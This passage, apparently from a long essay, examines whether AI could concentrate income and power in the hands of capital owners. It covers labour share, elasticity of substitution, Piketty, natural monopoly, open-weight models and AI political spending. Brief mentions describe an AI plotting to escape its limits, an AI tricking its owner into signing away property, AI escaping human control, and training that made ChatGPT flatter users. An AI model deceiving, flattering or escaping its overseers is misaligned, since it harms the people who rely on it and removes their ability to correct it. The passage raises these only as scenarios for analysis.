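*Neuromancer* also contains a warning for the owners. A rich family, the Tessier-Ashpools, has sealed itself inside a villa in orbit, much like one of Carvalho's households. The family owns two powerful AIs, one of which controls Case's employer and is plotting to free itself from the limits placed on it.

Several critics object that the whole picture of rule by owners depends on property rights surviving. Trammell and Patel take this for granted in *Capital in the 22nd Century* when they forecast that, without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything will eventually belong to whoever is richest when AI takes over the work, or to their heirs. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replies in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or a company. The row matters only because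 a state has the force, the information and the will to enforce it. Assuming that property is stable therefore also means assuming something about who will hold power.

Owners could lose their property by force, as the Aztecs lost their gold to the Spanish, an example from *On Owning Galaxies*. An AI far cleverer than its owner could also trick them into signing their property away in a legal contract. Or owners could lose it slowly, without a crime or a trick. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that people who contributed little to a competitive AI economy could not keep collecting most of its income, and compares them to the landowners whom industrialists overtook.

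There is some historical support for the slow version. 格隆 notes that in 1873 about 7,000 families held some 80 percent of the land in the British Isles, and that industrial warfare later helped to break the aristocracy's hold on power. The channel expects today's elites to lose power too, because AI is destroying the advantages they depend on, such as private information and large organisations. Chegg, which sold homework help, has lost more than 99.5 percent of its peak market value. But the same article reports that the big cloud companies are spending heavily on computing power. A new elite rose in the nineteenth century even as the old one fell, and there is no reason to think that couldn't happen now.

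In reply to the critics, Guive Assadi argues in an AXRP interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), that property rights have been so useful for coordination that very capable AIs would want them too. If so, AIs might hesitate to rob people, because doing so could weaken the system that protects their own holdings. *On Owning Galaxies* answers that AIs could respect one another's property and ignore ours. This limited point seems right, since European settlers respected each other's land titles while taking land from the people who already lived there.

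In the comments on *On Owning Galaxies*, Alexander replies that AI may keep following its company's published instructions. Those instructions would tell it to obey the law, and anyone who wanted to rewrite them for private gain would have to get past the staff, the shareholders and the government. Money could then keep its value, mainly because nobody had the time or the power to replace the existing order. Alexander offers this as one of several possibilities, and it depends on technical methods for controlling AI that do not yet work reliably.

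The objection rules out different versions of the neo-feudal forecast depending on how people lose their property. If AI systems escape human control entirely, it rules out every version in which people own the AI, including Laine's caste, Carvalho's households and the free moons. The AI systems would rule, and the former owners would be as unneeded as everyone else, so people who feared neo-feudalism would have no reason to welcome the result.

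If people stay in control of AI but legal ownership stops mattering, the objection defeats only the versions in which shareholders and their heirs rule. A trillionaire with no control over the AI would be at the mercy of the people who controlled it. But the inner circle in *AI 2027* and Carvalho's alliance of companies and security agencies would keep their power, because it comes from controlling the machines rather than owning shares.

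The objection is weakest against AI that can do nearly all paid work but cannot outfight or outwit a government. Courts could still enforce property rights against it, as they do now. For most people to lose their leverage at work, AI only has to be cheaper and better than they are at their jobs, which takes much less capability than overthrowing a state. For a period, perhaps a long one, the AI's owners could be secure while most people depended on them or on the government.

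Small owners might lose their property well before large owners do. *Keeping Capital is the Challenge* warns that as AI makes convincing falsehoods easier to produce, people will find it harder to prove what they own or check that they are receiving everything it entitles them to. A billionaire can pay auditors and lawyers to find out, but someone with a few shares in an AI company would probably have to trust what the company tells them.

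## How income could move from workers to owners

Premise 1 is that AI replaces most labour, so income moves from workers to the owners of capital. For most of the industrial era, workers' share of income stayed near 60 percent even as automation spread. Whether AI would change that depends largely on how easily capital can replace labour.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, written here as $s$, to measure how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Suppose wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines. If firms respond by using 2 percent more machinery per worker, $s$ is 2. If they use only half a percent more, because most machines still need someone to run them, $s$ is 0.5.

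In the standard model, workers and owners each earn what the last unit of labour or capital adds to output. If $K$ is the amount of capital and $L$ the amount of labour, then

$$\frac{\text{capital share}}{\text{labour share}} = c\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(s-1)/s},$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on technology. When $s$ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so piling up capital lowers the owners' share. When $s$ is above 1, it raises their share. When $s$ is exactly 1, the shares never move. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) gives the reason: if capital gets cheaper relative to wages, firms use proportionately more of it, so the totals paid to owners and workers stay in the same ratio.

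Suppose an economy produces $100,000 per worker, of which owners get $40,000 and the worker gets $60,000. Capital per worker then grows a hundredfold, but technology stays fixed, so nobody invents new kinds of machinery. With $s = 0.5$, the exponent is −1, so the ratio of the owners' share to the worker's falls from 0.67 to 0.0067. With $s = 2$, the exponent is ½, so the ratio grows tenfold, to 6.7.

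| | Output per worker | Wage | Owners' income per worker | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | 40% |
| After, if $s = 0.5$ | $165,600 | $164,500 | $1,100 | 0.7% |
| After, if $s = 1$ | $631,000 | $378,600 | $252,400 | 40% |
| After, if $s = 2$ | $2,116,000 | $276,000 | $1,840,000 | 87% |

With $s = 0.5$, the owners have a hundred times as much capital and earn 97 percent less from it. Trammell and Patel compare owners in this position to a few people who own all the oases in a desert. Any one of them can get richer by digging another well, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that together they earn less than before, and everyone who drinks it gains.

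With $s = 2$, the labour share falls from 60 to 13 percent, but the wage rises to 4.6 times its original level. Workers can therefore get much richer even as the labour share falls.

### When wages themselves would fall

The wage rises in every row of the table. In this model, adding machines cannot lower the average wage if technology stays fixed, whatever the value of $s$. Wages fall only if something else changes, most obviously what machines can do.

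The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so it falls when the labour share shrinks by a larger percentage than output per worker grows. If AI cut the labour share from 60 to 30 percent, output per worker would have to double to keep the average wage unchanged. If output per worker rose by only 50 percent, the average wage would fall by 25 percent.

Automation hurts wages most when the machine is barely better than the person it replaces. Suppose a call centre pays its agents $20 an hour and an AI system can do the same work for $19. The company saves a dollar an hour, and the agents compete for other jobs, which pushes down pay there. If the AI cost 50 cents an hour, the saving would be $19.50, and whoever received it would spend or invest it, which could create a good deal of demand for other work.

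Pay for particular skills can also move differently from the average. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI becomes able to do one task after another. A bookkeeper whose software takes over the invoices can move to tax returns, and may even earn more there. But once AI can do every task that bookkeepers are trained for, they lose the premium they earned for a scarce skill, and their pay drops to what it would cost to have a computer do the work. Wages adjust gradually if computing power limits automation. If the limit is software, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some people's pay, while people whose work AI cannot yet do temporarily earn large premiums.

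### Piketty on the past and the future

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars, wasteful heirs or heavy redistribution interrupt it. The rich save more and earn higher returns, so their capital grows faster than other people's. This makes incomes ever more unequal only if the extra capital keeps earning well as it accumulates, which requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1.

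Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about the past because the elasticity was below 1. People have only two hands, so a third hammer adds little, and an abundance of hammers makes hands more valuable. Several kinds of evidence support them:

- A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.
- Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares.
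- Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense if labour is what holds production back.
- Growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady. If machines could expand output without more workers, growth should have sped up as technology improved.

Piketty's main evidence against an elasticity below 1 comes from Britain and France. In the mid-twentieth century, both had less capital relative to output than before or since, and the capital share dipped, whereas an elasticity below 1 predicts a rise. But governments regulated capital unusually tightly in those decades. The economist Matthew Rognlie also found that the pattern reverses when he corrects for depreciation and prices and excludes housing, which isn't used to make other goods. Two countries in one unusual period are weak grounds for rejecting the rest of the evidence.

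We can't infer much about labour-replacing AI from any of this evidence. The elasticity reflects what machines can do at a given time, and every estimate is based on machines that needed people to build, run and repair them. A robot that can use a hammer replaces the worker who would have used it. If robots could also build and maintain more robots, capital could keep growing without running short of workers, and Piketty's mechanism would start to operate.

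### How unequal incomes could become

If nearly all income came from capital, the distribution of income would resemble the distribution of wealth, which is much more unequal. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone's wealth had the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the income Gini to about 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

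But richer and poorer Americans hold different kinds of wealth. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. A modest house in Kansas City doesn't help produce chips, robots or electricity, so an automated economy would not make it much more valuable. Company shares would gain far more value, and few people own many of them. In 2023, the wealthiest 1 percent of households held 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households owned, the next 9 percent held 39 percent, and the poorer half of the country held 1 percent. The Gini coefficient for shares is above 0.9. Ownership of private start-ups, which may gain the most from AI, is even more concentrated.

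If everyone then saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no losses, inequality would settle at a high level, with an income Gini of perhaps 0.95. In practice, people save different amounts and earn different returns, and even small differences compound over time, which could push inequality higher.

The wealth gap between two families living entirely on investments can widen if the richer one earns a higher return and reinvests a larger share of it. Suppose one family has $10 million, earns 10 percent a year and reinvests four-fifths of that, so its wealth grows by 8 percent a year. The other has $1 million, earns 7 percent and reinvests two-fifths, so its wealth grows by 2.8 percent a year. After 50 years, the first family has $469 million and the second has $4 million. The richer family started with 10 times as much as the other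 and ended with about 118 times as much.

Saving rates would probably differ, because the rich have long saved more than the poor. If some people kept saving more than others, for whatever reason, they would end up with most of the income. Returns also differ, partly because good investing has fixed costs, such as paying expert managers, that only the very wealthy can easily cover. From 1980 to 2010, the biggest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones. Many fast-growing companies also stay private, so ordinary savers cannot buy their shares. Private firms held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19 percent now. AI could narrow the gap in returns by giving small investors excellent, cheap advice, but that would not let them buy shares in private companies.

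Several forces that used to reduce inequality would also weaken. Capital accumulation would no longer raise wages and lower returns on capital. Talented founders could no longer overtake rich heirs once money could buy the same talent in the form of AI, as Laine also argues. Young people now save from their wages, so without wages they would have to rely on gifts and inheritance.

Poor countries face the same difficulty. For about 75 years they have, on average, grown faster than rich ones, mostly by importing machines and methods that made their plentiful labour more productive. If labour no longer mattered, each country's income per person would depend roughly on the capital it already had. Oil or minerals would help some, but natural resources bring in only about 5 percent of world income.

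Trammell and Patel's forecast assumes no heavy taxes on capital. It also depends on the capital share getting close to 100 percent, and the main economic objections concern whether that would happen.

### Whether capital would keep accumulating

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income substantially but thinks a rise to 100 percent needs much stronger assumptions. In addition to an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, it requires capital to keep growing faster than labour forever, so investors must always find it worth buying one more machine.

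Investors will buy another machine only if it earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Last year's AI hardware can lose value quickly because this year's is better. If it loses 30 percent a year and investors want another 3 percent, each new machine has to earn 33 percent of its price a year. If returns fell below that, the stock of machines would stop growing and capital's share of income would level off, perhaps at 70 or 80 percent.

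The earlier example supports this point, since with $s = 2$ a hundredfold increase in capital cuts the return on each machine by 54 percent. Investors would stop well before that point unless returns started very high or technology kept improving, as it presumably would. Better technology makes existing hardware obsolete quickly, but it also makes further investment attractive because the same money soon buys something better. Albrecht recognises that these have opposite effects on investment and does not claim to know which is stronger.

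Premise 1 doesn't depend on the answer, because even a capital share of 80 percent, twice the starting share in the example, would make ownership the main source of income. Albrecht's objection is a bigger problem for the forecast that whoever is richest at the start, or their heirs, would eventually own almost everything.

### Bottlenecks and the price of a worker

Another objection is that some essential work might always need people. Suppose AI and robots did everything in a hospital except comforting and lifting patients. Drugs, scans and surgery would become cheap, so hospitals could treat many more patients and would compete for the few people who could do the remaining jobs. Wages would then make up most of the bill for a hospital stay. Trammell and Patel agree that if labour remained a *bottleneck* for some important goods, demand for it would soar and the labour share might rise.

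Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an Anthropic advisory council, explains why such a bottleneck might not last. The more it held back the economy, the higher wages would rise, and the more computing power it would be worth using to replace the workers. Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Under these assumptions, AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy. People might still do other work, such as hospitality or crafts, because the computers would be more useful elsewhere.

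In the simplest case, in which growth depends on every kind of work, total output becomes

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_i c_i H_i\right).$$

Here $Q$ is the economy's computing power, $H_i$ is the number of people with skill $i$, $c_i$ is the computing power needed to replace one of them, and $A$ is the output from one unit of computing power. This formula adds people's output to computers' output, whereas before AI each multiplied the other's. A worker with skill $i$ earns $A c_i$. If replicating an hour of an accountant's work takes $30 of computing power, the accountant earns $30 an hour.

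In Restrepo's model, machines are perfect substitutes for labour. Albrecht says this would make labour worthless, but wages in the model stay above zero because a person who does a job frees a computer to do something else. However, wages stop growing while $Q$ keeps growing, so labour's share of income goes to zero.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, go back to the old methods and earn their old wages. This argument assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. But a farm in the zone would need land and energy, and data centres might outbid it for both. Restrepo accepts that the argument would then fail, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of energy and usable land. The argument also covers only total wages, so many workers could lose as long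 as others gained more.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between $10^{16}$ and $10^{18}$ operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about $10^{21}$. By those estimates, the brains of 8 billion people have at least 80,000 times as much computing power as all the computers. The labour share in the model would stay above half until computers matched the brains' total. Computing power may need to grow much less than that, because an AI doesn't have to imitate a whole brain to do someone's job.

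Restrepo's title comes from the observation that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that after AGI "we would not be missed". The earlier example with $s = 2$ shows how this can be true of well-paid people. At the start, output would fall by 84 percent if everyone stopped working. After the hundredfold increase in capital, the wage is 4.6 times higher, but output would fall by only 24 percent if everyone stopped working.

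### Work that people want people to do

Some buyers care whether a person did the work. A robot might one day play the violin perfectly, but part of the point of a concert is that a person is playing. In an interview with Patel, Alex Imas uses the term *relational sector* for goods and services whose value comes partly from having a human involved. Imas argues in the essay *What will be scarce?* that spending will move to this sector as AI makes other things cheap.

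Imas has some experimental support. Fortune (2026) describes a study with Kristof Madarasz in which people would pay roughly twice as much for the same product after learning that some others, picked at random, would not be allowed to buy it. In a second study, with Graelin Mandel, this premium for exclusivity was much smaller if AI had helped to make the product, because people assumed that AI could easily make more. These experiments can't show how much of a very rich society's income would go to human work. Machines can also make exclusive things if their owner limits the supply.

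Phil Trammell has worked out how powerful the objection could be, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose a person's satisfaction is

$$u = 10(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L}),$$

where $K$ is the quantity of machine-made goods and $L$ is the quantity of human-made goods. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods only 1, so this person has no great love of the human touch. Now hold $L$ at 1 and let $K$ grow. In a competitive market, prices follow the satisfaction that one more unit would bring. When $K$ is 2, human work gets about 12 percent of spending. When $K$ is 5, it gets 52 percent, and when $K$ is 10, it gets 99 percent. By then, the person has so many machine-made goods that another one is nearly worthless, while a second concert would still be welcome.

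Trammell nevertheless concludes that the labour share would probably fall towards zero, mainly because people keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and telephones to spend it on. Coca-Cola's share of US soft drink sales fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today. The original drink hasn't changed, but buyers have many more alternatives. AI could invent alternatives to human company and performance far faster than soft drink makers invented new flavours.

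Time is also scarce. A concert takes up an evening, and if machines offered a much better way to spend it, some people would not go even if the ticket were free. Money could also go to beaches and patented products, or to lawsuits and weapons, where each side spends more because the other does. Rich people who compete for status might prefer owning the biggest company to employing the most servants.

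For the objection to hold, work that people prefer humans to do would have to become a much larger part of the economy. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of US output, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6 percent. Care and teaching are much bigger and may keep employing people for longer, but nobody knows how many parents or patients would insist on a person if a machine were clearly better. Even a high labour share might not help most people, because a few stars could earn much of the income. However, Trammell's argument relies heavily on analogies with products such as soft drinks, and people may be harder to replace. For example, people still prefer to watch humans play chess, although computers have been better at it for decades.

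### What the US figures show so far

The labour share in the United States is at a record low. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026 (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half. A narrower Bureau of Labor Statistics measure covers businesses and counts part of self-employed people's earnings as pay for work. On that measure, the labour share fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8 percent in the second (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026).

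Most of this decline predates today's AI. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, June 2026) calculated that the share had fallen 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level. The second-quarter drop added about one more point. The share has fallen about 11 points since 2000, so roughly three-quarters of the decline happened before the pandemic, and before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

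Tax law also caused part of the decline. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein cites work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on doctors, consultants and other professionals who own their firms. Changes in the tax code encouraged many of them to take their earnings as profits instead of salaries. Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share since 2000 to this relabelling.

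Economists disagree about the rest. Their explanations include older kinds of automation, the growth of a few very profitable firms, higher mark-ups on prices and weaker bargaining power among workers. If older automation was an important cause, the early date of the decline would not count against premise 1 but would suggest that machines had already begun to shift income towards owners through a milder version of the same process. Forethought cites a study by Joachim Hubmer that supports this view. It found that richer Americans spend more of their money on goods that take a lot of labour to produce, which should have raised the labour share as the country grew richer, but that new uses for capital outweighed this effect.

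AI does not seem to explain much of the recent fall either. The labour share also dropped during recoveries from earlier recessions, and Liberty Street Economics found that its post-pandemic path resembled those of the 1980s and 1990s. Almost all of the decline happened within industries, rather than through shifts towards industries that employ fewer people. Richard Audoly, one of the New York Fed economists, told S&P Global (2026) that the labour share seems to be coming down in all industries. If AI were the main cause, the fall would probably be larger in the industries that use it most. The labour share had also been falling for two decades before AI agents were available to firms, so a falling share is not the sure sign of their adoption that Haver Analytics takes it to be.

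Bernstein calculates the change in the labour share as pay growth minus inflation minus productivity growth. The share therefore falls whenever productivity, which is output per hour of work, grows faster than pay after inflation. Since the end of 2019, hourly wages have risen by 3 percent after inflation and profits by 50 percent, so workers are paid slightly more but receive a smaller share of income. Productivity grew by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That growth is respectable, but far lower than one would expect if machines were taking over most work.

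Crosby noted in September 2026 that unemployment was still relatively low. Trouble would show up earlier in hiring, because a firm can stop recruiting juniors without dismissing anyone. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, is based on records from a large payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed ones after late 2022. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew. This is consistent with AI replacing beginners first. But young people in a few occupations earn a small part of all wages, so their losses can explain very little of the fall in the labour share.

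In May, Paul Krugman (2026) described in *The New Inequality* a shift from inequality based on education to inequality based on who owns capital. By October, he was somewhat less pessimistic about technology favouring capital over labour, and more sceptical of the extreme scenarios. He was increasingly concerned that AI would lower the pay for many traditionally well-paid skills. That loss might not show up in the labour share. If AI cut programmers' pay by $50 billion a year and electricians earned $50 billion more from building data centres, the labour share would stay the same.

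## Whether AI wealth would gather in few hands, and what power it would buy

If AI moved most income from workers to owners, those owners could be a few families or everyone with a pension. Premise 2 is that they would be few, and that their wealth would give them power over everyone else. A small minority already owns most company shares, so part of the premise could hold even if AI did not concentrate wealth further. Several features of the industry might concentrate it further.

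### The natural monopoly dispute

Training a leading AI model is very expensive, but using it to answer one more question costs very little. Economists call an industry a *natural monopoly* if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. If $C(Q)$ is the cost of producing a quantity $Q$, the condition is

$$C(Q_1 + Q_2) < C(Q_1) + C(Q_2).$$

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, warned that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly.

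Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to run it for all its users. One firm could serve everybody for $6 billion, while two firms with half the users each would spend a total of $7 billion. The single firm is cheaper, but only by a seventh, and customers who preferred the second firm's model might pay the difference. If training cost $50 billion, one firm would spend $55 billion and two would spend $105 billion, and the second firm would have trouble finding investors.

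Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, think the industry looks more like the cheaper case. GPT-4 cost OpenAI roughly $100 million to train, and some estimates for GPT-5 are near $1 billion, but the company's revenue for 2025 was likely to exceed $13 billion. They concede that the leading AI companies lose a lot of money, which they attribute mostly to investment in research and growth. These losses seem a bigger problem for their argument than they allow, because a company that stops after one good model soon falls behind. It has to pay for research every year, so the fixed cost of staying in front is much higher than the cost of one training run.

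Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that an expensive lead doesn't last. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a $1 billion model two years later for $125 million. They suggest that nineteenth-century railways would have been a much less troublesome monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast. Performance also improves slowly as computing power grows, so a company with a tenth of the leader's budget may end up only slightly behind. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, which easily outperformed GPT-4, although that figure leaves out the research behind the model.

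An AI company might also gain a monopoly through its users. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, and some scholars expect AI to work similarly, because a popular company can train its next model on its users' conversations. Goldstein and Salib reply that the leading models now improve mainly through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. A company using this method needs well-designed problems more than it needs users. They accept that user data might become important again for physical work. For example, an AI might learn to be an electrician by watching through a camera and telling a person what to do.

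Prices so far look competitive. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (word fragments) for its o3 model, but $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, released in August 2025. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot launched that model at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that it scored 55 on a widely used index, compared with 58 for Opus. The legal scholar Barnett (2026) sees little reason for antitrust action yet, because the big platforms compete with one another and with specialised rivals.

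### How long a lead lasts

Moonshot later released Kimi K3.1 Pro as an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. If such models stay nearly as good as the best ones, nobody can charge much for access to AI.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each leading open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are secret. Developers can tune a model to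 questions they have seen, so the secret tests are probably the better guide.

By any of these measures, the leaders are only months ahead. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the leaders can charge monopoly prices only for things no open-weight model can do yet. Once a free model drafts contracts well, the price of drafting a contract falls towards the cost of running the computers. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves the open ones in "perpetual catch-up". That could keep the leaders very profitable as long as there are valuable tasks left to unlock. But if an open-weight model could do nearly all paid work, most employers would not need anything better. The leaders would keep their advantage mainly in contests such as war, share trading and AI research, where being ahead of rivals matters.

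AI research is the most worrying of these, because AI that speeds up its owner's research could turn a short lead into a decisive one. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes a report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own development. If the leader moves twice as fast, a rival three months behind has twice as much progress to make up. If the pace keeps doubling, a company with a three-month lead could eventually have AI that replaces researchers while its rival's AI only helps them.

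The leader would also have to keep its best AI to itself, or its rivals could use it to speed up their own research. It would then give up sales while still paying for the computers. Raschka's figures cover only public models, so they cannot show whether this is happening, and Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The public gap has risen and fallen without a clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

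### The capital singularity

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on who trains the best model. Information is cheap to copy, so in a competitive market its price falls towards zero. A small laboratory that discovers a useful material may earn almost nothing from it, because others can copy the discovery. A huge company can keep such a discovery secret, manufacture the material and combine what it has learned with its other knowledge. AI worsens the small laboratory's position by helping everyone else extract value from whatever the laboratory publishes.

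Owners would therefore profit from merging. If any two owners are worth more combined than separately, merging has no natural stopping point. Vincent and colleagues use the term "capital singularity" for the extreme case, in which one or very few owners hold nearly all financial and market power.

Whether AI wealth would gather in few hands depends on how value grows with size. Suppose the value of a pool of capital and information is proportional to its size raised to the power $a$. Merging two equal pools raises their total value by 7 percent if $a$ is 1.1, but lowers it by 7 percent if $a$ is 0.9, in which case the owners would do better to keep them separate. Vincent and colleagues assert that combined pools would always be worth more but do not measure by how much. Goldstein and Salib think that extra user data, at least, brings diminishing returns and could even make a model worse,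 as when training on users' approval made a version of ChatGPT flatter people. Large organisations are also hard to run, although AI managers might make that easier.

Vincent and colleagues doubt that open-weight models would solve the problem, partly because people need capital to profit from them. Moonshot's experience supports this. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Running the model for millions of people took an enormous number of chips, even though anyone could soon download it for free.

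### Developers, suppliers and shareholders

The dispute over natural monopoly is about the companies that develop AI models, but those companies could compete fiercely while others got rich. Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which the world economy grows by 10 percent a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045. Four AI companies take in $10 trillion a year each, but competition holds their profit margins to 1 percent, about the same as American grocery shops. Each company makes a profit of $100 billion a year, a smaller share of the world economy than Google's profit is today. Goldstein and Salib think wealth might be more equal in this world than it is now.

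Low profits at four companies don't show that, because in this scenario the companies pay out $39.6 trillion a year in costs, much of it for computing power and energy. The distribution of wealth therefore depends heavily on who owns the chips and power stations. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a company elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the gains, and that the chip industry looks more concentrated than AI development. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2025, Taiwan's TSMC had about 70 percent of the market for making chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia had a near-monopoly on designing AI chips before Google and others began to challenge it.

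Energy and land have far more owners. The United States alone has nearly 3,000 electric utilities, and no company is close to controlling all the places where a data centre could go. AI companies often lack permission to build, however. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the politics of AI, reports that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in US data centre capacity. People who live near these sites can withhold their approval whether or not anyone wants their labour, though a company can look for another town or country.

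The most profitable companies may also be ones that use AI rather than make it. Carvalho recalls that in the late 1990s investors expected the internet's biggest profits to go to equipment makers such as Cisco. Google, Facebook and Amazon did better by building services on top of that equipment. A firm that sells AI accountants or AI lawyers could expand even faster, because it would not have to hire anyone. Carvalho also worries that AI companies with government backing could borrow cheaply and buy up land, energy and chip suppliers until they owned much of the economy. Amazon has already bought a nuclear-powered data centre in Pennsylvania for $650 million.

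None of these figures shows how many people own the companies, and ownership can be narrow or broad however many companies compete. At present, shareholding is the most unequal layer, and much of AI's growth has happened in private companies. In February 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and OpenAI announced a $110 billion round with money from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Small savers could not invest directly in either round, although anyone with a typical American index fund held a tiny indirect stake through Amazon and Nvidia.

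Competition between AI companies makes AI cheaper for customers but does little to spread ownership. The argument that ownership will be concentrated depends less on natural monopoly than on how unequally shares are already held, which would matter much more if wages stopped being most people's main income.

### How owners turn wealth into power

Many technology companies give their founders a separate class of shares with extra votes. If a founder owns 14 percent of the shares and each carries ten votes, while everyone else's carry one, the founder has 62 percent of the votes. The founder can then outvote all the other shareholders, even if millions of people own most of the company through their pensions. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through a structure of this kind.

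The legal scholar Julie Cohen makes this kind of control central to her account of "tech oligarchy" in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025). She starts from the political scientist Jeffrey Winters's definition of oligarchs as people who use extreme wealth to gain and protect lasting personal advantages. Many powerful people are not oligarchs in this sense. A senior judge's power, for example, comes from an office rather than a fortune, and ends on retirement.

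Cohen thinks technology oligarchs have two further sources of power. Company law lets them keep personal control as their firms grow, and the firms run infrastructure that millions or billions of people cannot avoid using. A national regulator can fine such a firm, but the same person will still control it and the country will still depend on its services. Cohen also argues that these oligarchs would rather remake the state to suit themselves than weaken it, whatever they say about deregulation, because they rely on a strong and wealthy state to make money. Cohen's main American example is the Department of Government Efficiency, through which Elon Musk set out to reorganise federal agencies in 2025.

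Cohen calls this account speculative, and it fits the United States much better than China, where the state has more power than wealthy owners do. Even in the United States, wealthy owners can get what they want only through particular means, some of which work better than others.

### Elections and lobbying

In the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies and their investors spent heavily on candidates for Congress. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and a few wealthy individuals. Much of it went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. The donors followed the example of the crypto industry, which had spent large sums on elections and lobbying to fend off regulation.

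The largest network, Leading the Future, wants a single federal law to override state rules on AI. Gage reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. The network entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that its biggest bet was on the Republican candidate for the Senate in that state. Hashim concluded the next morning that the industry's groups had done badly, while groups that favour stricter safety rules had done very well. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts the AI and crypto industries together and finds that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Across those twelve races,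 the two industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

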